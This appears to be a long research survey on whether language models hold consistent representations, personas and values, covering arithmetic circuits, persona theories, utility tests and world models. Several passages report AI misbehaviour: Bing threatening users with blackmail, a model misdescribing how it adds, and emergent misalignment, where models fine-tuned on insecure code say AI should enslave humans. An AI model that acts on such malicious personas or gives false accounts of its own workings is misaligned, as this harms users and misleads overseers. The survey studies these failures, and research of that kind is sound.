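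Some of that evidence is behavioural. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it gave the right total in all three attempts. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it was wrong all three times. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects. They think this could mean either that it had learned one procedure for addition or that its separate procedures now covered more cases. If correct answers are compatible with FER, behaviour can support the hypothesis but can hardly count against it, so a fair test has to examine the network itself.

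In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, all now old, do arithmetic. They looked most closely at Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations part by part to see which parts affected the answer. A few attention components copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. From about halfway through the model, the small networks in each layer build up the answer at that position, and about 200 units per layer are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

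Most of these units detect simple patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and slightly raises the probability of all 31 numbers in that range. If another unit raised the probability of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get a boost from both, and units that detect other patterns could separate those three. The model can then output 158 without any single unit computing it, because more of the active units raise the probability of 158 than of any other number.

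Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to patterns of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". The collection differs from memorization because each detector covers many problems, and from a schoolbook algorithm because the detectors do not work through the digits in order. Switching off a few of the detectors that apply to a problem greatly reduced accuracy, both in the finished model and at earlier stages of training. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. Even addition and subtraction rely partly on different units. For each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important units are not important for any of the others.

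In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng found a similar progression in multiplication. Models first learn shortcuts that need only a few of the input digits, then add more complex patterns as training continues. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while a middle digit depends on many more.

### One sum by two paths

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a more compact arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one approximate and one exact. For 36 + 59, the approximate path combines the rough sizes of the numbers, something like "around 40 plus around 50", and puts the sum near 92. The exact path uses only the last digits. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

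In general, if E is the rough estimate and r the last digit, the answer is the number closest to E that ends in r. This is correct whenever

|E − (a + b)| < 5

so the estimate can be off by up to four without causing an error. Here it is off by three. An estimate of 89 would be off by six, and the same procedure would give 85.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Its circuit has no carrying step. This mismatch is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add by predicting answers, and nothing in training connected the two. The model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

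Kumar and colleagues count both this circuit and the many local rules found in Othello networks as signs of FER. Their reading of the circuit is open to question because both paths contribute to every sum and together determine the answer, provided the estimate is close enough. The procedure is unfamiliar, but more systematic than using a separate method for each range of numbers.

### A shared adding machine

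Other researchers describe addition in language models as a single algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent each number as a point on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as small networks do in modular addition.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model reuses its method of addition in different contexts. The FER hypothesis predicts that it does not. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as a circle and could have moved six steps around it.

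It also represents numbers on circles, one for each of several periods. The position on each circle gives the remainder after dividing by that period. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the company behind the study, the sum 6 + 8 splits into smaller sums that the model solves in parallel:

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
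|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Circles with periods of 20, 50 and 100 help to distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and other numbers with the same remainders.

The same 28 units in one layer perform most of this calculation for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off the rest of that layer's small network instead left accuracy at 86%. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Goodfire explains that a network has a limited number of weights, so training favours using the same ones for related tasks.

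This is strong evidence against one form of the hypothesis, since "how to add numbers" is the example Kumar and colleagues use when they define a fractured concept. However, it comes from one small model and one operation, and the researchers had to make the circular signals ten times stronger than normal to steer the answers. The shared method also does not extend to the final answer. When the model got a months question wrong, its activations still carried the correct sum in 63% of the tests (for twenty months after October, the sum is 30). In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to turn the result into a month. It also could not do explicit modular arithmetic with 12, although converting 14 to February amounts to taking the remainder after dividing by 12.

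The two accounts of arithmetic may largely describe the same units at different scales. Nikankin and colleagues would call a unit that fires when both numbers are odd a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would treat a similar unit as part of the circle with period 2. A detector for results between 150 and 180 fits the circular scheme less well, and Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as one part of a more complicated mechanism. Whether the mechanism is a patchwork depends on whether its parts cover every case in a regular way, and a list of what each unit detects is not enough to determine that.

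### When redundancy is a defect

Llama's circles carry overlapping information, since the remainder after dividing by 100 determines the remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10. Like the extra frequencies in modular addition, the smaller circles widen the margin between the right answer and its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two units that track odd and even, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer. The overlap works as a check on errors, much as extra digits in a bank account number help catch typing mistakes.

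The duplication in the skull network had no such benefit, since changing one weight was enough to spoil the picture. Overlapping parts help when they contribute to the same answer and make different errors. Copies used in separate contexts cannot correct one another, and revising one leaves the others out of date. Such copies may do no harm while the network stays fixed and the questions stay familiar, which is why Kumar and colleagues say the harm arises in learning and in unfamiliar cases.

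Researchers also disagree about how disorganized large networks are. Sheppard and colleagues report that Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), published by Goodfire, suggests that large networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* also holds that networks' internal structure reflects the structure of the outside world. Sheppard and colleagues accept that the orderly shapes found for weekdays, colours and counting are signs of good representation. As evidence of disorder, they cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. FER would predict such a drop, but it could also occur if a model with a sound internal method read the prompt unreliably. They also warn that nobody can yet reliably tell a poor representation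 from a good one that people find alien.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may explain the conflicting findings. Representations of topics with plenty of training text could approach UFR while those of thinly covered topics remain fractured, because many more functions fit a small set of examples than a large one, and most of them are irregular. Some support comes from experiments on grokking, in which the number of training steps before a network generalizes rises exponentially as the training set shrinks. Small sums and the months of the year are among the best-covered topics in training text, so a shared mechanism for them is weak evidence that models have one for a subject with only a few papers.

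## The case that consistency belongs to a trained character

On a third view, a persona can be consistent, or the single conversation in which it appears, even if the network's weights are not. Proponents of the unified and patchwork views both look for consistency in the weights. But a network that learns to continue human text has to continue the text of people who disagree, so the same weights can produce a doctor's advice, a conspiracy theorist's post and a villain's speech. Contradictions among these need not be a flaw in the network, just as a disagreement between two characters is not a flaw in a novel.

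### Role-play without a script

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, set out an early version of this view for chatbots built on base models. Before the conversation, the software inserts a hidden passage that introduces an assistant and gives sample dialogue. The network continues the document, and the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. The user's messages add to the description of the character, so a user can change the character without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AI systems are stock figures in fiction, so the training text contains examples of both.

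They add that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor knows the part in advance. The network produces a probability distribution over continuations, and many different characters may fit the text so far. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had not settled on an object at the start. Its answers are consistent with one another but do not come from a fixed belief. A chatbot that first wrote the object down in text hidden from the user would not have this problem.

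Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no authentic voice for a user to uncover. Users who trick a chatbot into being abusive show that the network can produce an abusive character, but they learn nothing about what the network "really" believes.

### The assistant as one character

Developers now put far more work into post-training, which makes one character the default. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant is like. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so training the network to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like someone who would give it.

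In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose the network starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning and 1% that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant writes code with a security hole 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with such a hole, the probability of malice rises to about 34%, and after a second, independent one, to about 96%. Malicious characters do other things besides writing bad code, so the rest of the system's behaviour should change too.

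Claude models sometimes write as if they were human, which fits this account. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Nothing obvious in post-training would reward such claims, but most characters in the pretraining text are human.

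Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was combining two incompatible versions of the Assistant, one that answers no to apparent trick questions and one that knows arithmetic. They attribute other inhuman mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray the character. These explanations may be right, but they make the theory hard to refute, because human-like mistakes count as support and inhuman ones can be attributed to poor portrayal. They also imply that a persona explains values and manner better than knowledge and skill, since an honest and careful character still gets a product wrong if the network cannot multiply.

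Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the system's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that set up a conversation, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might, and the trained character seemed to be absent. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads would lead to a harmless question about dice, and tails to a request for a program to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So post-training changed what the network wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant, which a theory about the Assistant alone does not obviously predict.

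### Which entity holds the beliefs

Philosophers have also asked what a language model's beliefs would belong to if it had any. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids deciding whether models have real beliefs by defining quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this standard is very easy to meet, and Chalmers grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map would meet it.

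Chalmers considers several candidates for what holds these quasi-beliefs. The model, meaning the architecture and weights, behaves too differently across contexts to qualify. A particular machine doesn't qualify either, because one conversation may move between servers and each server handles many conversations at once. Another candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. A thread continues even if the company switches models mid-conversation.

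Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, would count two minds in a conversation that switches models partway through, because they think too much is lost in the switch. The new model receives the words of the conversation but not the stored internal states that attention draws on, so it has to compute its own. Where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to rhyme on "rabbit", a model that took over after the first two words of the line might aim for "habit" instead.

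They add two candidates based on personas. One is the stretch of a conversation in which a single persona is active. The other is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona, in whichever conversation it appears. The main argument for both is coherence, since a conversation can begin with a helpful assistant and end with a character whose values are incompatible with the assistant's. They count it against the first candidate that the later character still has access to everything the earlier one stored. They draw a comparison with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whom people still regard as one person even though his personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. They leave the choice open.

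The choice determines what counts as a contradiction. If beliefs belong to a thread, a model that gives opposite answers in two conversations has not contradicted itself. Smolin and Wilder branched a model's reasoning, compared the beliefs on each branch, and found reason to attribute beliefs to individual instances in some circumstances. But someone who consults a model in hundreds of separate conversations needs its answers to agree across them as well as within each one. The persona view would help that person only if the same character, with the same beliefs, appeared in every conversation.

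### Traits as directions in the network

Such a character needs some stable basis in the network. Beckmann and Butlin describe a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for finding one. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to suppress it. They recorded the activations h in both cases and subtracted the averages to get a persona vector:

v = mean(h when the trait is shown) − mean(h when it is suppressed)

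Steering with v then strengthens or weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues found seven such vectors in two small open models, including ones for evil, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. The same vectors predicted how the models' personalities would shift after further training. This is good evidence that one internal quantity can influence many outputs, but weaker evidence for a whole character because, as *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out, experimenters construct a persona vector from a contrast they have selected.

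Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, 4 directions captured 70% of the variation among these averages, while Qwen 3 32B needed 8 and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. If every role were a separate creation, the averages would differ in many more directions. The main direction in all three models ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. Lu and colleagues called it the Assistant Axis. It also promoted helpful human characters in the base models, so post-training had not created it from nothing.

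Lu and colleagues then used a conversation that gradually led a model to describe itself as conscious. The model's activations drifted away from the assistant end of the axis, and the claims disappeared when the researchers stopped the drift. Beckmann and Butlin followed this up in Qwen 3 32B by editing only the stored states of the model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The persona therefore persisted partly through the model's internal states, not only through the text. Beckmann and Butlin call this experiment preliminary.

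A persona may influence a model's preferences as well as its tone. In a study by Gilg and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and Butlin, one direction in the model's activations tracked how much the model favoured a task. Values along this direction were high for creative writing and low for phishing emails when the model played the assistant, but high for phishing when it played an evil persona. The network seems to have one scale of preference, and the active persona determines where each task falls on it. If so, it makes little sense to ask what the network prefers without specifying the persona.

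This also bears on Congdon's objection that a single instruction to play a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions than beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply that roles can be shallower than personas. They cite evidence that a convincing historical role leaves a model's internal representation of what is true largely intact, while harmful training changes it more broadly.

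### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the persona view comes from harmful training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for code followed by a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate of malicious answers rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models.

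They compared these models with three controls. One was trained on secure code and another on complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in its examples had asked for the flaws, for instance to use in teaching. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third control is the most informative because its training examples contained the same replies and differed only in what those replies implied about the assistant's intentions. The persona selection model predicts this difference in outcome.

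Research on models' internal features also supports this view. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature that became more active after harmful training and could be used to strengthen or suppress the misalignment. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In a similar study of four open models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in models that had received no harmful training, which produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

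Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then scored how evil the replies were to 822 prompts from real users. Before the harmful training, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training examples inside the network:

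distance = 1 − cos(activations for the prompt, average activations for the training prompts)

The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more evil the reply, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure comes from groups of up to 20 prompts, and the correlation is probably weaker for single prompts. Misalignment also fell by an average of 52.5% when the researchers kept the content but changed the format, recasting advice as code or code as advice.

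They also tested whether different kinds of harmful training lead to the same internal direction. In one model, the directions after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those after medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medically trained model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the code-trained version's direction from it instead raised them to 15.3%. A single "evil character" direction shared by all three kinds of training could not produce these results.

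Their direct comparison with personas is less convincing. They instructed models without harmful training to act evil and found almost no link between distance and evil replies, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average includes −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the prompted evil replies were not evenly spread across distances either. An instruction to act evil may also produce only a shallow role. The other results still narrow the persona account considerably. Whatever character the training brings out appears much more strongly in some contexts than in others, which makes it a weak basis for consistency.

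A model that becomes misaligned can also become less consistent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer 30 questions about moral attitudes while playing each of 100 characters, with ten repeats of every question. They measured the stability of a character's answers as the inverse of their spread over the ten repeats. Averaged over four models, stability fell by 75% after training on insecure code. GPT-4o also gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time after this training, compared with 19% before it and 48% after training on secure code.

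It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning by itself caused much of the drop. When answers varied, they usually moved by one point on the six-point scale after secure code, whereas about half to three quarters moved by two points or more after insecure code. After insecure code, GPT-4o's answers were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. None of the models showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so the ability to keep a character steady seems to be partly separate from knowledge, as the persona view implies. But the training did not simply replace one coherent character with another.

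### Do a model's values form one system?

A character with principles should also rank outcomes in a stable way. In *Utility Engineering*, published in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested this by giving models many forced choices between two outcomes. They then fitted a utility, a number for how strongly a model favours each outcome. Every outcome x has a mean μ_x and a spread σ_x, and the model should pick x over y with probability

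P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the means are equal and approaches 100% as the mean of x rises further above the other.

In a made-up case, a model chooses between saving a forest, a museum and a stadium, with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a spread of 0.5 for each. The formula predicts that it picks the forest over the museum 76% of the time, the museum over the stadium 76% of the time, and the forest over the stadium 92% of the time. If the first two figures held but the model picked the stadium over the forest 60% of the time, no set of means could fit its choices. The forest's mean would have to be higher than the museum's, the museum's higher than the stadium's, and the stadium's higher than the forest's.

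Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer, and the fit improved, as models became larger and more capable. They concluded that value systems emerge with scale. However, a good fit shows only that the choices follow one ranking under the test conditions. A forced choice also prevents a model from expressing indifference, so a slight leaning can look like a preference.

Also in 2025, Khan and colleagues argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey-style measures of models' values shift with the question format. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, reported an extreme case from personality tests on now-old models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how well each of 120 statements described it. With identical prompts, it gave the same rating in all three runs for 87% of the statements. When the researchers reworded the answer options, for instance from "Strongly agree"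 to "Completely Aligned", that share fell to 12%.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo had its earlier questions and answers in its context, the share under rewording rose to 70%. This fits the idea that consistency belongs to a conversation. Such consistency may not be worth much, because a model can match its earlier answers even if those were arbitrary. The history also moved the model's answers away from the ones it gave without the history.

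A model can have stable rankings and still be affected by format. If it favours whichever option comes first, asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers cancels the bias, so a utility function may fit well even though many single answers depend on the order. A stricter test would fit the utility function in one format and use it to predict choices in another. Smolin and Wilder ran this kind of test on beliefs. They posed the same decision as a probability threshold, as a trade-off between two kinds of error and as a bet, then fitted their model to two of these formats and predicted answers in the third. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models but much worse for weaker ones. Format may therefore matter less in the best current models than it did in GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least for questions of fact. Gilg and colleagues' findings about preferences suggest that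 even a utility function that passed such a test might describe only the persona active at the time.

### Teaching the principles directly

If training shapes a character, developers can try to describe the character they want. Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's character and values. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the network to draw on, since fiction has few AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It is also looking for ways to train models on the reasons behind the principles.

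Training a model on descriptions of an AI's behaviour can be enough to change how the model behaves. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They included no examples of Pangolin doing so, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Tice and colleagues later put descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly into pretraining data, and the finished assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

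Documents can also change how a model generalizes from its own conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Standard alignment training made it behave safely in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented the broader misalignment altogether.

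Training a model on examples of conduct can also teach it the principle behind them. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on immediate reactions that stem from one core belief. A questionnaire showed that the models acquired the belief, and for two of the three kinds of belief, it also predicted their behaviour outside the questionnaire. Examples of good conduct might therefore teach a principle that nobody has stated, though a bad one might be learned if the examples are careless.

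These experiments show that training can move a model's conduct in a chosen direction, which is different from making its answers agree with one another. A model could become kinder on average and still vary as much as before from one wording or conversation to the next. Researchers could test for this by asking Costa and Vicente's repeated questions before and after training a model on a set of principles. The test is worth running because training on secure code, Costa and Vicente's control, made the models' answers much less stable even though its content was harmless.

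## The case that the architecture is the obstacle

Training gave the Othello and modular-addition networks an orderly internal structure that nothing in their design required. Some critics see the lack of such a requirement as the real problem. They argue that consistency needs parts that present networks lack, such as symbols that keep their meaning from one sentence to the next, or a record of the current situation that the system keeps updating. On this view, more data and better training can bring a network closer to consistency but cannot guarantee it.

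### Thoughts built from reusable parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn made an early version of the argument in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which criticised the neural networks of the time. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A traveller who memorises a phrase book can know one sentence without the other, because they learn each entry separately, but native speakers have no such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this is because speakers build both sentences from the same parts by the same rule.

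Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought and inference. Someone who concludes that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also conclude it from a sentence that lists three people. A network could have separate units for the two premises and link only one of them to the conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that an engineer could add the missing link, but they object that nothing in the design guarantees that a network capable of one inference is capable of the other, so a network is systematic only by luck or by someone's choice.

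In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) restates the challenge as a dilemma. If network theories cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate theories of the mind. If they explain it by implementing sentence-like symbols in the network, they are no alternative to the older theory. The second outcome matters to a theorist of the mind, but it would suit anyone who just wants a consistent model.

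Transformers are less exposed to the objection than the networks of the 1980s. They apply the same weights at every position, so "John" starts out with the same representation in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", though later layers could still handle the two sentences differently. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni showed that training can produce much of the systematic behaviour that the design doesn't guarantee. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one puzzle, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The meanings changed with every puzzle, so the network could not memorise them and had to learn how to combine words. It got roughly 80% correct on new puzzles, about the same as people,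 but failed on tests that needed longer outputs than it had seen in training. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that plain networks also learn to recombine the parts of tasks as data and network size grow, provided the training tasks cover enough of the possibilities.

These results show that ordinary networks can become systematic for a reason other than luck. A training process that reliably produces systematic networks is arguably the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, though a weaker one than a built-in rule. Current models still have gaps. For example, GPT-5.4-mini has trouble rewriting "if A then B" as "if not B then not A". People also find the second form harder, so human reasoning may be less systematic than the argument assumes.

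### A record of the current situation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a related complaint about how language models represent whole situations. His *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of entities. A video game has one. Its programmers can point to where it stores a character's location and to the code that changes it, but nobody can do this for the information a language model holds about a person.

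Marcus's main example is chess. After White's first move only 20 positions are possible, and a model can get through the opening by imitating recorded games. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and imitation stops working. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture a knight with a pawn that could not move without exposing its own king to check. Marcus concludes that the models can recite the rules but never form a representation of the board to apply them to.

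Those models are now old, and their mistakes are poor evidence about the architecture. Small transformers trained only on lists of moves do represent the board, in Othello and in chess. One case is enough to show that a transformer can do this, even if, as Marcus says, the Othello result is the only solid one of its kind. The illegal moves of ChatGPT and o3 must therefore have come from what those models learned and how they used it. Marcus has a stronger argument about reliability. A chess program updates its board with the same code after every move, whereas the Othello network assigns more and more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on.

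*ChessBench* (2026), a report written by Claude, supports Marcus. Claude Opus made a legal move 8% of the time without a list of all the legal moves and 73% of the time with one. The report attributes the difference to a missing board. But a missing board cannot explain why the model still failed 27% of the time when it had the list.

Marcus favours hybrids such as the chess program Stockfish, in which a neural network evaluates positions while ordinary code tracks the board and generates the moves. This works because a programmer can write down all the rules of chess. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes earlier attempts to do the same for everyday situations. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU could answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block, but hand-built models like it could not cope with realistic settings. By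 the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them.

### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also thinks AI systems need world models but wants them to be learned. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that language models cannot be reliable because they write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

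P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a probability e = 0.1% of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer stays correct with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. For 10,000 tokens, the probability is less than one in 20,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind it: every token carries the same risk, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption of equal risk. They argue that only some tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, can derail a text, and cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. They also assume that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than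 the text, but their evidence does not establish this. If the share stays at 9%, a text ten times as long has ten times as many decisive tokens, and the probability of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's errors are independent of one another. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. The researchers then altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often models got the 100th turn wrong, even models with over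 200 billion parameters. Errors are therefore not independent, and here the dependence makes the results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text continues a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on the 100th turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, which would imply about one error per 10,000 additions if errors were independent. If the model wrote ten tokens for each addition, a 0.1% risk of error per token would have given it less than one chance in a billion of finishing correctly.

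Small random errors still limit some long tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit procedure for tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As the tasks got longer, accuracy fell as it would if small errors accumulated. This supports LeCun's account of how long tasks fail, but it also means that the models did not lose track of the method, which a patchwork of heuristics might have done.

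### Whether models recover

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose that a text which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each token. The probability of being on track after n tokens is then

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 0.1% and r = 1%, the probability levels off at about 91%, however long the text becomes. A modest ability to recover therefore makes failure occasional rather than inevitable. Miranda proposes fitting this kind of model to real systems but reports no results.

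Models do recover from some mistakes. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On school-level word problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the mistake remained in their reasoning. Qwen3 4B more often corrected the mistake openly, in 43% of cases on those problems and 82% on harder ones. They also found a direction in the activations that separated silent recoveries from ordinary runs, and strengthening it made the models better at detecting mistakes.

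The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When the smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on the school problems without interference, it gave the right answer only about one time in nine. This figure leaves out mistakes that the model noticed and fixed while still reasoning, so it understates recovery. Even so, an inserted false sum is probably easier to catch, because it clashes with what the model would have written. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also found that training models on artificial mistakes did not teach them to correct their own, even when the artificial mistakes covered the plausible ones.

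Small open models seem to struggle mostly with noticing that something is wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that outside signals of doubt steered such models away from mistaken reasoning, though the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the mistake was. Recovery also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason recover two to three times as often as ordinary assistants on tasks that reward working step by step, but less often on a test of logical reading comprehension.

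The compounding argument therefore does not prove that token-by-token models are doomed, though it fairly describes a model that cannot tell when it has gone wrong. Some broader impossibility results do not favour a new architecture either. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that every model must err somewhere. They list all possible models and define the correct answers to differ from the first model's answer on the first question, the second model's on the second, and so on. The proof covers every computable system, including any hybrid.

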